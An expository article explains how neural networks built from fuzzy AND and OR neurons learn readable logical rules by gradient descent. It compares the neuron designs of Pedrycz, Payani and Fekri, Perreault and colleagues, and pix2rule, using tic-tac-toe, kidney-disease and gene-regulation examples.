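# How neural networks with fuzzy AND and OR neurons learn logical rules by gradient descent

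## Logical rules, truth degrees and gradient descent

A logical neuron is an artificial neuron that computes an AND or an OR of its inputs. A network of such neurons learns from labelled examples by gradient descent, as ordinary neural networks do, but after training a person can read its weights as if-then rules. McCulloch and Pitts justified the first artificial neurons in 1943 on the grounds that these could model AND and OR, and Pedrycz defined trainable AND and OR neurons in 1993 (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*).

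The attraction is greatest where somebody has to answer for a decision. Perreault and colleagues trained networks of this kind on the records of 400 patients and arrived at four rules that classify all of them correctly. One rule reads: if albumin is not zero, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3, then the patient has chronic kidney disease. A doctor can dispute that line by line. (The same researchers warn that 400 patients are few, and that a perfect fit does not prove the rules right.)

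### Rules, and how many of them there are

A condition, which logicians call a literal, is a true-or-false statement about the input or the negation of one, such as "the centre square holds an X" or "the centre square does not hold an O". A conjunction is an AND of conditions and is true only when all of them are true. A disjunction is an OR and is true when at least one of its members is true. A disjunction of conjunctions is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A set of rules for one class is usually written this way, with each conjunction as a rule, and an input belongs to the class if it satisfies at least one of them.

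Tic-tac-toe offers a case in which everybody knows the right rules beforehand. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame*, a dataset that Aha (1991) created, lists all 958 boards on which a game can end if X moves first. Each of the nine squares holds an X, an O or a blank, and the label records whether X has won. Number the squares 1 to 9, row by row, and write $X_1$ for "square 1 holds an X". The exact rule is then an OR of eight ANDs, with three conditions in each:

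$$
\text{X wins} = \bigvee_{\text{lines } ijk} (X_i \wedge X_j \wedge X_k)
$$

Here $\wedge$ means AND, and the large $\bigvee$ means an OR over all eight lines: the rows 123, 456 and 789, the columns 147, 258 and 369, and the diagonals 159 and 357. The top row, for example, contributes the conjunction $X_1 \wedge X_2 \wedge X_3$.

Other formulas fit the data equally well. In a preliminary test, Perreault and colleagues obtained a network that classified every board correctly and had the right rules for the three rows and three columns, but in place of each diagonal it had the rule "no O on this diagonal". The two versions classify all finished boards identically. Any line of three Os meets both diagonals, so a board that O has won always has an O on each. A drawn board has no blanks, so a diagonal without an O would be all Xs, and the game would not be a draw. The versions differ on an empty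 board, but the dataset contains none, so no learner could determine from these examples which version its user intended.

Finding such a formula is hard because there are so many candidates. A conjunction over $n$ true-or-false statements can include each statement, include its negation or leave it out, so there are $3^n$ conjunctions. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) give the same count in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) gives the number of conjunctions with $p$ conditions as $\binom{n}{p}2^p$, and summing this over all $p$ also gives $3^n$, by the binomial theorem.

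For tic-tac-toe, *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) turns the nine squares into 27 statements, three per square. These can form $3^{27}$ conjunctions, about 7.6 trillion. Most are contradictions or repeats, since a square cannot hold both an X and an O. Removing these leaves $7^9$, about 40 million. But the full rule needs eight conjunctions, and there are roughly $10^{56}$ ways to choose eight from 40 million.

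Researchers have usually dealt with this by restricting the form of the rules. Payani and Fekri's *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* (2019) notes that $L$ statements allow $2^{2^L}$ different true-or-false functions, and that a system which accepts only a plain conjunction of un-negated statements cuts this to $2^L$. Limiting the length of the rules also helps. Over 27 statements there are only 23,400 conjunctions of exactly three conditions, few enough for a computer to check them all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an algorithm that does this, in the style of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It starts with every conjunction of the permitted length, deletes each one that is true on some negative example, and joins the rest with OR. The algorithm can never delete a correct rule, so the result makes no errors on the training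 boards.

It is not much use to a reader, though. Each diagonal remains in at least eight versions, because the condition on each of its three squares can be either "is X" or "is not O". The starting list also grows quickly. With 100 statements and six conditions per rule, it has 76 billion entries.

### Why gradient descent cannot train a true-or-false choice

Gradient descent avoids the list altogether. It keeps one set of numbers and improves all of them a little at a time.

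An artificial neuron multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If $f$ is the step function, which is 1 when the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise, one can write the tic-tac-toe rule into a network by hand. A neuron with weight 1 on $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, weight 0 on everything else and a bias of −2.5 outputs 1 only when all three conditions hold. Seven similar neurons cover the other lines. A last neuron, with weight 1 on each of these eight neurons and a bias of −0.5, outputs 1 when at least one of those eight does. Two layers can therefore express the rule, but it is difficult to learn the weights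 from examples.

Training starts from random weights. The network computes an output for a labelled example, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the label. The chain rule of calculus, applied backwards through the layers (backpropagation), then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

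$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

Gradient descent doesn't work with a step function. If the sum inside a neuron is −0.4, the output is 0, and if the label is 1, the squared error is 1. Raising a weight on an active input by 0.1 changes the sum to −0.3, but the output is still 0 and the error is still 1. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Such derivatives give gradient descent no direction to move in, and the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls them "uninformative". The same problem arises in choosing the conditions for a rule. If a condition is included only when its weight is above 0.5, moving the weight from 0.30 to 0.31 changes neither the rule nor the loss.

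One remedy is to keep the step and invent a derivative for the backward pass, as *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) did with the straight-through estimator. The other is to replace the step with a smooth function. The standard choice is the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u/s})$, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 around $u = 0$, more gently when the scale $s$ is larger. In the example above, with $s = 1$, the output at −0.4 is 0.40 and the squared error is 0.358. Raising the sum to −0.3 lowers the error to 0.330, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. But the scale cannot be too small. At $s = 0.01$ the curve is nearly a step again, and its slope at −0.4 is about $4 \times 10^{-16}$.

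### Truth degrees

The drawback of the smooth curve is that the neuron now outputs 0.40, which is neither true nor false. If the next layer is to take an AND of such values, we need a definition of AND that covers inputs like 0.8 and 0.6.

Fuzzy logic, a branch of logic developed for vague statements such as "this person is tall", has several answers. It replaces true and false by truth degrees, numbers from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), and usually takes the negation of $a$ to be $1 - a$. A function that extends AND to truth degrees is a t-norm. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, give the requirements: the order and grouping of the inputs must not matter, raising an input must never lower the result, and an AND with 1 must leave the other input as it was. The matching OR is a t-conorm, which follows from the t-norm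 $T$ by De Morgan's law, the rule that "a or b" is the same as "not (not a and not b)":

$$S(a,b) = 1 - T(1-a,\,1-b)$$

Three pairs dominate the literature. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.6 they give six different numbers:

| Version | AND | OR | 0.8 AND 0.6 | 0.8 OR 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $ab$ | $a + b - ab$ | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(a + b - 1,\ 0)$ | $\min(a + b,\ 1)$ | 0.4 | 1 |
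| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | $\max(a, b)$ | 0.6 | 0.8 |

All three versions agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but they differ for values in between. The product version treats truth degrees as probabilities of independent events. Łukasiewicz's version adds up how far each input falls short of 1. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.6 fall short by 0.2 and 0.4, so their conjunction falls short by 0.6 and has a truth degree of 0.4. In Gödel's version, a conjunction is as true as its least true member.

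No fuzzy logic keeps all the laws of ordinary logic. In ordinary logic, "a and a" is equal to a, and "a and not a" is always false. With $a = 0.8$, Gödel's AND gives 0.8 for "a and a", which keeps the first law, but 0.2 for "a and not a", which breaks the second. Łukasiewicz's AND keeps the second law but breaks the first, giving 0.6 for "a and a". The product breaks both, giving 0.64 and 0.16. It is still a popular choice for logical neurons, partly because it can be read as a probability, though Perreault and colleagues concede that the independence this reading assumes is false for most networks with more than one layer.

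Fuzzy versions of AND and OR all have a slope that gradient descent can use. If the first input to the product AND rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the second stays at 0.6, the output rises from 0.48 to 0.54, and backpropagation can pass this rate of change to earlier layers. But a user who wants logical rules must eventually round the truth degrees to true or false. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.6 both round to true, so rounding before the AND gives true, but their product is 0.48, so rounding after it gives false.

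Some researchers represent false as −1 and true as 1, so negation is a change of sign. A degree $a$ on the 0-to-1 scale becomes $2a - 1$, so 0.8 becomes 0.6. Minimum and maximum work unchanged on this scale, but the product and Łukasiewicz formulas have to be converted. Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, let truth degrees be any real number except zero. Positive numbers count as true and negative numbers as false, and their magnitude has no logical meaning.

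### What a readable result would be

Accuracy is a poor measure of success on tic-tac-toe. According to OpenML's notes on the dataset, about 65.3 per cent of the boards are wins for X, so a network that always outputs "X won" is right that often. Macro-F1 corrects for this by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of boards assigned to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's boards that the network finds) for each class, then averaging over the classes with equal weight. The constant network scores about 0.40. Another formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the classes before taking their harmonic mean. Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5.

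A network that classifies every example correctly may still be hard to read. Perreault and colleagues measure readability by the number of rules and their average size. On tic-tac-toe, their network and an earlier one, the Rule-based Representation Learner, both classify every board correctly. Theirs learns the eight true rules, each with three conditions. The earlier network learns about 314 rules on average, which include only three quarters of the true ones. XGBoost, a strong classifier that nobody tries to read as rules, has an F1 score of 99.91 per cent on the same boards. Labelling the boards correctly is therefore easy, and the dataset is useful for testing whether a network learns the eight true rules.

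The extracted rules should be few and short, but they must also give the same answers as the network, or they don't explain how it classifies. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) attempts a more faithful translation from network to rules, and its rules performed better than those obtained by simply cutting off the weights at a threshold. For some problems, no small set of short rules can reproduce the network's answers. Perreault and colleagues use a dataset about a balance scale, which tips to the side with the larger product of weight and distance. That rule is easy to state, but it compares quantities, so a DNF formula has to spell out all 625 cases.

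There are four main designs for a neuron that might yield such rules:

- Payani and Fekri, and later Perreault and colleagues, build the neuron as a fuzzy AND or OR and give each input a gate, a weight whose size says how far the input takes part.
- Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, keep the ordinary weighted sum and constrain the bias so that the neuron acts as an AND or an OR.
- Daniele and van Krieken compute every AND as a minimum and every OR as a maximum, because these are the operations that agree with true-or-false logic when one keeps only the signs.
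- Petersen and colleagues' *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) lets each neuron learn which of the 16 possible two-input logical operations to perform, a design that later researchers have extended to convolutional and recurrent networks, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) recounts.

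## The view that a neuron should be a fuzzy AND or OR with a gate on each input

A plain fuzzy AND has no weights, so gradient descent has nothing in it to adjust. The earliest remedy, from 1993, was to combine each input with a weight of its own, by a logical operation, before combining the inputs with one another. Pedrycz (1994), in *Neural Networks*, describes the design for any t-norm $T$ and t-conorm $S$:

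$$
\text{OR neuron: } y = \underset{i}{S}\; T(x_i, w_i) \qquad\qquad \text{AND neuron: } y = \underset{i}{T}\; S(x_i, w_i)
$$

The OR neuron takes the AND of each input and its weight, and then the OR of the results. A weight of 0 turns its input into 0, which has no effect on an OR, and a weight of 1 leaves the input as it was. The AND neuron takes the OR of each input and its weight, and then the AND of the results, which reverses the meaning of the weights. "$x$ or 1" is always 1, which has no effect on an AND, so a weight of 1 removes the input and a weight of 0 keeps it. To express "squares 1, 2 and 3 all hold an X", an AND neuron needs weight 0 on those three statements and weight 1 on the other 24. Perreault and colleagues call the convention counterintuitive. It makes a network awkward to read, since a weight of 1 includes an input in an OR layer and excludes it in an AND layer.

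Pedrycz built a trainable DNF formula by feeding a layer of AND neurons into a single OR neuron and supplying each input $x$ together with its negation $1 - x$. He trained it by gradient descent, sometimes from a starting point found by a genetic algorithm. Hirota and Pedrycz (1994), in *OR/AND Neuron in Modeling Fuzzy Set Connectives*, described a compound unit that feeds the same inputs to an AND neuron and an OR neuron and combines their outputs with another weighted OR. The unit is a pure AND when the weights on the AND and OR outputs are 1 and 0, a pure OR when they are 0 and 1, and a mixture for values in between, so training can fit the connective to the data.

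### The product neuron

Payani and Fekri (2019), in *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks*, rediscovered these neurons in the product version and turned the AND weights round. They began with what a weight ought to do. Each input $x$ gets a gate weight $m$. At $m = 1$ the input takes part, and at $m = 0$ the neuron should behave as if the input were not there. For an AND, that means replacing the input by 1, and for an OR, replacing it by 0:

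| Input $x$ | Gate weight $m$ | Value passed to an AND | Value passed to an OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They then chose two formulas that fit the table, $1 - m(1-x)$ for the AND and $mx$ for the OR.

More than one formula fits the table, because it covers only the four corners, where $x$ and $m$ are each 0 or 1. The power $x^m$ also fits the AND column (taking $0^0$ as 1). But for a false input with a gate weight of 0.1, $1 - m(1-x)$ is 0.9 while $x^m$ is 0, so with $x^m$ an input that barely counts could make the whole conjunction false.

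Perreault and colleagues supply a better reason for it. A conjunction is true when each input satisfies the statement "either this input is not needed, or it is true". Let $m$ be the truth degree of "this input is needed", so that "not needed" has degree $1 - m$. The product version of OR, $a + b - ab$, then gives

$$(1 - m) + x - (1 - m)x = 1 - m + mx = 1 - m(1 - x).$$

The statement has to hold for every input, and the product version of AND multiplies these terms together. For a disjunction, the corresponding statement is "at least one input both belongs to the rule and is true". "Belongs and is true" has degree $mx$, and the product OR of several terms is 1 minus the product of their negations. The two neurons are therefore

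$$
\text{AND}(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - m_i(1 - x_i)\bigr), \qquad \text{OR}(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - m_i x_i\bigr).
$$

When all inputs and gate weights are 0 or 1, these formulas reduce to ordinary logic. In the AND, an input with gate weight 0 contributes a factor of 1, and an input with gate weight 1 contributes its own value. The output is therefore 1 exactly when all the selected inputs, those with gate weight 1, are 1. The output of the OR is 0 exactly when all its selected inputs are 0. The AND is also equivalent to the version of Pedrycz's neuron that uses the product operations, which multiplies terms of the form $x + w - xw = 1 - (1-w)(1-x)$. Substituting $m = 1 - w$ gives the modern formula.

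In *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues adopted both formulas for a network of alternating AND and OR layers, but changed how the weights stay between 0 and 1. Payani and Fekri had passed each trainable number through a sigmoid, which approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. Wang and colleagues instead updated each gate weight directly by gradient descent, then clipped it, setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. A gate can then close or open completely, and once every gate has done so, the soft and discrete networks have identical outputs.

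Before that point the neuron only approximates a rule. For example, an AND neuron with gate weights 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 outputs $1 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$ for inputs (1, 1, 0) and $1 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for inputs (1, 0, 1). It behaves much like "the first and the second", the rule a reader would get by rounding its weights.

With many inputs, the rounded rule can be a poor approximation of the neuron. Suppose the conditions that matter are all true, and the neuron has fifty other inputs, all false, each with a gate weight of 0.05. Each false input multiplies the output by 0.95, so the output is $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08, which is close to false even though the rounded rule is satisfied.

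The effect is worst at the start of training. On tic-tac-toe, the 27 statements and their negations give 54 inputs, exactly 27 of which are false on any board. If every gate weight started at 0.5, each AND neuron would output $0.5^{27}$, less than one hundred-millionth, on every board, and the gradients would be tiny too. Payani and Fekri ran into this problem with large inputs and advise setting a few randomly chosen gates close to 1 and the rest to about 0.001. With gates at 0.001, fifty false inputs lower the output of an otherwise satisfied AND neuron only to about 0.95.

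### Why each condition has a gate of its own

The gates matter most when there are many candidate conditions. In *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks*, Payani and Fekri learn rules about relations, such as that A is less than B if A is less than some C and B comes directly after C. Three variables and two relations ("less than" and "comes directly after") give 18 possible conditions for such a rule. An earlier system by Evans and Grefenstette assigned a weight to every pair of conditions, which would take 153 weights here and could not represent any rule with three conditions. An AND neuron with one gate per condition needs only 18 weights and can represent all 262,144 subsets of the conditions. Payani and Fekri also considered using a softmax (a function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1) to pick the conditions, but rejected it because it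 requires fixing the number of conditions in advance and converged very slowly on large inputs. They later used their gated neurons in reinforcement learning, in *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming* (2020).

In one of their 2019 experiments, Payani and Fekri compared these neurons with ordinary ones on random true-or-false functions of ten bits. They trained a DNF network and an ordinary two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons on examples of each function. When each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, both networks soon made no errors on 1,000 test inputs. When each bit was 1 with probability 0.75, the DNF network again reached zero errors and stayed there, while the ordinary network still made occasional mistakes after an hour of training.

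In another, harder experiment, Payani and Fekri trained an ordinary network and a logical network to recover the erased bits of an error-correcting code by repeating one learned step three times. After three repetitions, the ordinary network had the lower error rate. With more repetitions, it got worse and the logical network got much better. This is what we would expect if the logical network had learned the step itself and the ordinary network had learned a good approximation to three steps, although Payani and Fekri acknowledge that longer training and a penalty on invalid outputs might have helped the ordinary network.

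### Negation, unrecorded causes and probabilities

In all these networks, negation requires a second copy of every input and therefore twice as many weights. It also allows a neuron to open the gates for a condition and for its negation together, which makes a conjunction that can never be true. Perreault and colleagues replace the two gates by one signed weight $A_i$ between −1 and 1. Its size is the gate weight, $m_i = |A_i|$, and its sign selects the condition: $z_i = x_i$ if $A_i$ is positive and $z_i = 1 - x_i$ if it is negative. They also add a bias to each neuron, $a$ for an AND and $o$ for an OR:

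$$
\text{AND}(x) = a\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - m_i(1 - z_i)\bigr), \qquad \text{OR}(x) = 1 - (1 - o)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - m_i z_i\bigr).
$$

With $a = 1$ and $o = 0$, these are Payani and Fekri's neurons again. The truth degrees themselves stay between 0 and 1. Pedrycz warned in 1994 against moving them to a scale from −1 to 1, where the product of two false inputs, $(-1)\times(-1)$, is true. A signed weight doesn't cause this problem, because its sign only determines whether the neuron uses $x$ or $1 - x$.

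Recent evidence that negation matters is hard to interpret. In *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks*, Innerebner, Bartl and colleagues (2026) used product neurons with signed weights to predict which articles readers of a Danish newspaper would click. The chance that their network ranked a clicked article above an unclicked one was 0.692. When they restricted the weights to between 0 and 1, it fell to 0.523, hardly better than guessing. They attribute the fall to the loss of negation. However, they restricted the weights by replacing the hyperbolic tangent with the sigmoid, which also changes the initial gate weights. A parameter near zero gives a gate weight near 0 with the hyperbolic tangent but near 0.5 with the sigmoid. Neurons with many half-open gates have almost constant outputs, as in the tic-tac-toe calculation above, so the different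 starting weights may have caused some of the fall.

The biases account for unrecorded causes. Suppose the task is to recognise green balls and the data include shape but not colour. The best available rule is "it is a ball", and $a$ is the probability that a ball is green. In the kidney example, $a$ is the probability that a patient who satisfies a rule has the disease, and $o$ is the probability that a patient who satisfies none of the rules has it. Perreault and colleagues estimate both from the training data after fixing the rules, so a doctor who reads a rule also learns how often it holds.

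They also interpret the gate weights as probabilities. An input's truth degree is the probability that a particular object is, for instance, a ball, while a gate weight is a degree of belief about the definition of the class. A weight of 0.8 on "ball" means an 80 per cent belief that everything in the class has to be a ball, and a weight of −0.8 means an 80 per cent belief that nothing in the class can be one. A single weight cannot represent some belief in both, so it has to pass through 0 to change sign.

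Under this interpretation, a gate weight of 0.05 on each of the fifty false inputs is a 5 per cent belief that the rule needs that input. If the fifty beliefs are independent, the probability that the rule needs none of these inputs is $0.95^{50}$, or 8 per cent, so an output of 0.08 is correct. On average, such beliefs imply two or three further conditions, all false in the example. A person who expected a rule of about three conditions, and had already found three, would not hold fifty separate beliefs of this sort.

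The interpretation depends on three assumptions of independence. Perreault and colleagues call one of them "total open-mindedness", and that example depends on it. Under this assumption, learning that the rule requires one condition does not change the belief that it requires another, so a rule that already requires "green" is no less likely to require "red". They also assume that whether an object has a property gives no information about whether the rule requires that property, which is plausible as long as one does not yet know whether the object belongs to the class.

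The remaining assumption, which they describe as the least realistic and false in most cases, is that the concepts in the same layer are independent of one another given the input. If a ball's colour is unrecorded, for example, "heavy green ball" and "bouncy green ball" both depend on whether it is green, so they tend to be true or false together, but the formulas treat them as independent.

Avoiding this assumption would require a table of probabilities for every combination of values in two neighbouring layers. For two layers of ten neurons, the table has about a million entries, and the computer has to recalculate it after every training step. Perreault and colleagues tried the exact calculation on small random networks, ten layers deep and two to six neurons wide, and found a negligible difference in accuracy. This is reassuring, but such narrow networks are weak evidence about one with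 128 candidate rules, the size they use in their main experiments.

None of the three assumptions matters once everything is discrete. If every input is 0 or 1, every signed weight is −1, 0 or 1, and the biases are $a = 1$ and $o = 0$, then every factor in the products is 0 or 1 and the neuron computes its rule exactly. No uncertainty remains, so dependence between uncertain things makes no difference. The assumptions can still influence which rules the network finds, because the weights lie between these discrete values during training.

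Redundant rules can also influence the result when some inputs are measurements. Perreault and colleagues use a sigmoid to turn a measurement such as haemoglobin into a truth degree. Near the boundary, this degree lies between 0 and 1. If two nearly identical rules each have a truth degree of 0.8, the product OR gives 0.96, as if they were independent evidence. Redundant rules therefore bring the output closer to the label and lower the loss. On the kidney data, the researchers merged five trained networks and simplified the result. Eleven rules remained, although the four mentioned earlier are enough.

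### Recovering the rules of gene networks

The strongest results for these neurons come from data without measurements or noise. A Boolean network is a simple model of how genes control each other. Each gene is on or off, and fixed rules determine its next state from the current states of all the genes. A gene might switch on if gene 4 is off, or if gene 1 is on and gene 2 is off. This rule is a DNF formula. A network of $n$ genes has $2^n$ possible states, each with exactly one successor.

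Perreault and colleagues took four such models from biology whose rules are known: the cell cycles of mammals, fission yeast and budding yeast, and flower development in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. They trained networks on 8, 16, 40 or 80 per cent of all the transitions and measured their accuracy on held-out transitions, in two rounds of five-fold cross-validation. They compared the results with those of four other methods, taking some of the figures from other researchers' publications. The closest competitor was NN-LFIT, which trains an ordinary neural network and then approximates it by logical rules.

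| Share of transitions | Method | Mammalian (10 genes, 23 rules) | Fission yeast (10 genes, 24 rules) | Budding yeast (12 genes, 54 rules) | *Arabidopsis* (15 genes, 28 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Perreault and colleagues | 92.42 | 91.59 | 97.03 | 100 |
| 8% | NN-LFIT | 96.60 | 98.80 | over 5 hours | over 5 hours |
| 16% | Perreault and colleagues | 98.46 | 97.69 | 99.57 | 100 |
| 16% | NN-LFIT | 94.35 | 99.80 | over 5 hours | over 5 hours |
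| 40% | Perreault and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | NN-LFIT | 99.89 | 99.92 | over 5 hours | over 5 hours |
| 80% | Perreault and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | NN-LFIT | 99.91 | 99.87 | over 5 hours | over 5 hours |

Given at least 40 per cent of the transitions, the logical networks made no errors on any of the four models. They also scaled better. NN-LFIT did not finish within the five-hour limit on the two larger models, and the other methods that finished reached at most 77 per cent on budding yeast and 90 per cent on *Arabidopsis*.

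With little data, NN-LFIT was sometimes ahead, on the mammalian model at 8 per cent of the transitions and on fission yeast at 8 and 16 per cent. Perreault and colleagues write that the other methods never reach perfect accuracy, but their table has one exception, since LF1T, a purely symbolic method, scored 100 per cent on fission yeast with 80 per cent of the transitions. The accuracy of the logical networks seems to depend more on the number of examples than on the number of rules. Eight per cent of the transitions is about 80 examples for a model with ten genes and about 2,600 for *Arabidopsis*, where that share was enough for a perfect score.

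The networks mostly learned the true rules, sometimes in another form. On the mammalian model, one network found every rule except one that two others made redundant. On *Arabidopsis*, a network learned "gene 7 is on" as two rules, one for when gene 10 is also on and one for when it is off. A network trained on too little budding yeast data learned a wrong rule for gene 9. Two of the true rules for that gene require gene 6 to be off and genes 7 and 9 to be on. One of them also requires gene 10 to be on, and the other requires gene 11 to be off. The network dropped these last two conditions, which left a single rule that is too general. Given the other rules for gene 9, this one gives the wrong answer in 64 of the 4,096 possible states. The error barely changes the accuracy, but anyone who reads the rule can see it and test it.

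These conditions are favourable because the correct answer is a DNF formula by construction and no example has a wrong label. Perreault and colleagues conclude that their training method does not generally produce good predictors for data with no underlying logical rules.

### What one weight tells a reader

The best argument for this design is that a reader can interpret each gate weight by itself. A reader cannot do this with an ordinary neuron, because three weights of 1 make an AND if the bias is −2.5 and an OR if the bias is −0.5.

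In the product formulas, by contrast, each weight sets its own bound on the output. In an AND neuron, a false condition with gate weight $m$ contributes a factor of $1 - m$. No other factor can exceed 1, so the output is at most $1 - m$, whatever the other weights and inputs are. If $m$ is 0.9, for example, the output is at most 0.1. In an OR neuron, a true condition makes the output at least $m$. In either neuron, an input with $m = 0$ has no effect.

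This also lets an engineer who already knows some of the rules set the corresponding gates before training and read the revised rules afterwards. Perreault and colleagues recall that Towell and Shavlik tried this with ordinary neurons in 1994. Inserting the initial rules was easy, but training spread the knowledge over so many weights that nobody could extract it again.

The guarantee covers what the neuron computes, which may include conditions the task doesn't need. A rule for a row of three Xs could also include "square 1 does not hold an O" with a gate weight of 1. That condition is true whenever the rest of the rule is, so removing it would not change the output or lower the loss, and gradient descent can leave it in. In *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks*, Payani and Fekri therefore finish by switching off each remaining condition in turn and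 deleting it if the loss stays the same.

The guarantee is also of little use for weights in the middle of the range. Perreault and colleagues give the example of a neuron with weights of 0.80 on "ball", −0.65 on "green" and 0.15 on "heavy", which they admit is difficult to interpret. The neuron outputs 0.85 for a light ball that is not green and 0.30 for a light green ball, so it roughly detects balls that are not green. They get the same rule by rounding the weights to 1, −1 and 0.

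In a larger network, the extracted rules can depend heavily on how the weights are rounded. Innerebner and colleagues extract rules by ignoring every weight below a chosen threshold. With the same trained weights, their news network yields a formula with an average of 175 logical operators at a threshold of 0.4, 91 at 0.5, and 27 at 0.6.

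## The view that an ordinary weighted sum is enough if its bias is tied to its weights

The neuron that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 can compute AND and OR without fuzzy logic. Its inputs and output are 0 or 1, and it fires when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold, unless an inhibitory input is active. With $n$ excitatory inputs, a threshold of $n$ makes it an AND and a threshold of 1 makes it an OR.

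Adjustable weights make this harder, because the right threshold depends on the weights, which training changes at every step. Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) does not tie the threshold to the weights. Its system, KBANN, translates rules written by an expert into a network of ordinary neurons, then trains the network by backpropagation.

KBANN turns each conclusion into a neuron and each condition into a link. Suppose the expert has two rules for A, "A if B, C and D" and "A if D, E, F and G". No single weighted sum can express both, so KBANN creates a neuron for each rule and another that takes their OR. For the first rule, each of the three links could have a weight of 4, with the threshold at 10. If all three conditions hold, the sum is 12 and a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.88. If one fails, the sum is 8 and the output is 0.12. KBANN also adds inputs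 that the expert thinks are relevant but did not use in the rules, adds links with zero weight between neighbouring layers, and shifts every weight by a small random amount, so that training can add conditions the expert left out.

On two problems in DNA analysis, the trained networks classified new examples better than a wide range of other learning systems, and KBANN could use rules that contained a good deal of misinformation. But training could stop the neurons from acting as logical gates, as Riegel, Gray and colleagues point out in *Logical Neural Networks* (2020). For example, if training raises an AND neuron's three weights from 4 to 6 and leaves its threshold at 10, the neuron fires when at least two of its three conditions are true, instead of only when all three are. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) adds that learning new rules often corrupted the initial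 ones.

### A bias computed from the weights

In pix2rule, training cannot move the bias separately. Cingillioglu and Russo represent false as −1 and true as 1, and compute

$$
y = \tanh\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Bigr), \qquad \beta = \delta\Bigl(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Bigr).
$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The user sets $\delta$ to 1 for an AND and −1 for an OR. The bias is recalculated from the formula whenever a weight changes.

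A positive weight stands for the condition "$x_i$ is true" and a negative weight for "$x_i$ is false". Either way, a condition that holds adds $|w_i|$ to the sum and one that fails subtracts $|w_i|$. If there are $n$ weights of equal size $w$ and $k$ of the conditions hold, the weighted inputs add up to $w(2k-n)$. The bias is $\delta(w - nw)$, so the value that enters the tanh is

$$u = w\bigl(2k - n - \delta(n-1)\bigr).$$

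For $\delta = 1$ this is $w(2(k-n)+1)$. It equals $w$ when all $n$ conditions hold, $-w$ when one fails, and less when more fail, so the output is positive only if every condition holds. For $\delta = -1$ it is $w(2k-1)$, which is $-w$ when no condition holds and at least $w$ when one or more do, so the neuron is an OR. With weights of size 6, the output is always within 0.0001 of 1 or −1, however many conditions there are.

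(Cingillioglu and Russo's own derivation drops a failed condition from the sum instead of subtracting it. That gives half a weight in the place of the maximum, which they then put in by hand. Subtracting the failed condition, as the neuron does, gives their formula directly.)

The proof needs equal weights, and trained weights are rarely equal. Let $S$ be the total size of the weights on the conditions that fail. With $\delta = 1$, the value entering the tanh is

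$$u = \max_i|w_i| - 2S,$$

so the neuron outputs true as long as $S$ is less than half the largest weight. It is a proper AND only if every non-zero weight is larger than that. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, for example, either of the last two conditions can fail without making the output negative, but both cannot. This neuron computes "the first, and at least one of the others", which makes it an entangled neuron, one that no single conjunction or disjunction describes.

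### Rules between AND and OR

Values of $\delta$ between −1 and 1 also have a meaning when the weights are equal. The formula for $u$ is positive when

$$k > \frac{n + \delta(n-1)}{2}.$$

At $\delta = 0$ the neuron takes a majority vote. With five weights and $\delta = 1/2$, $k$ must exceed 3.5, so the neuron computes "at least four of the five", an example of an M-of-N rule.

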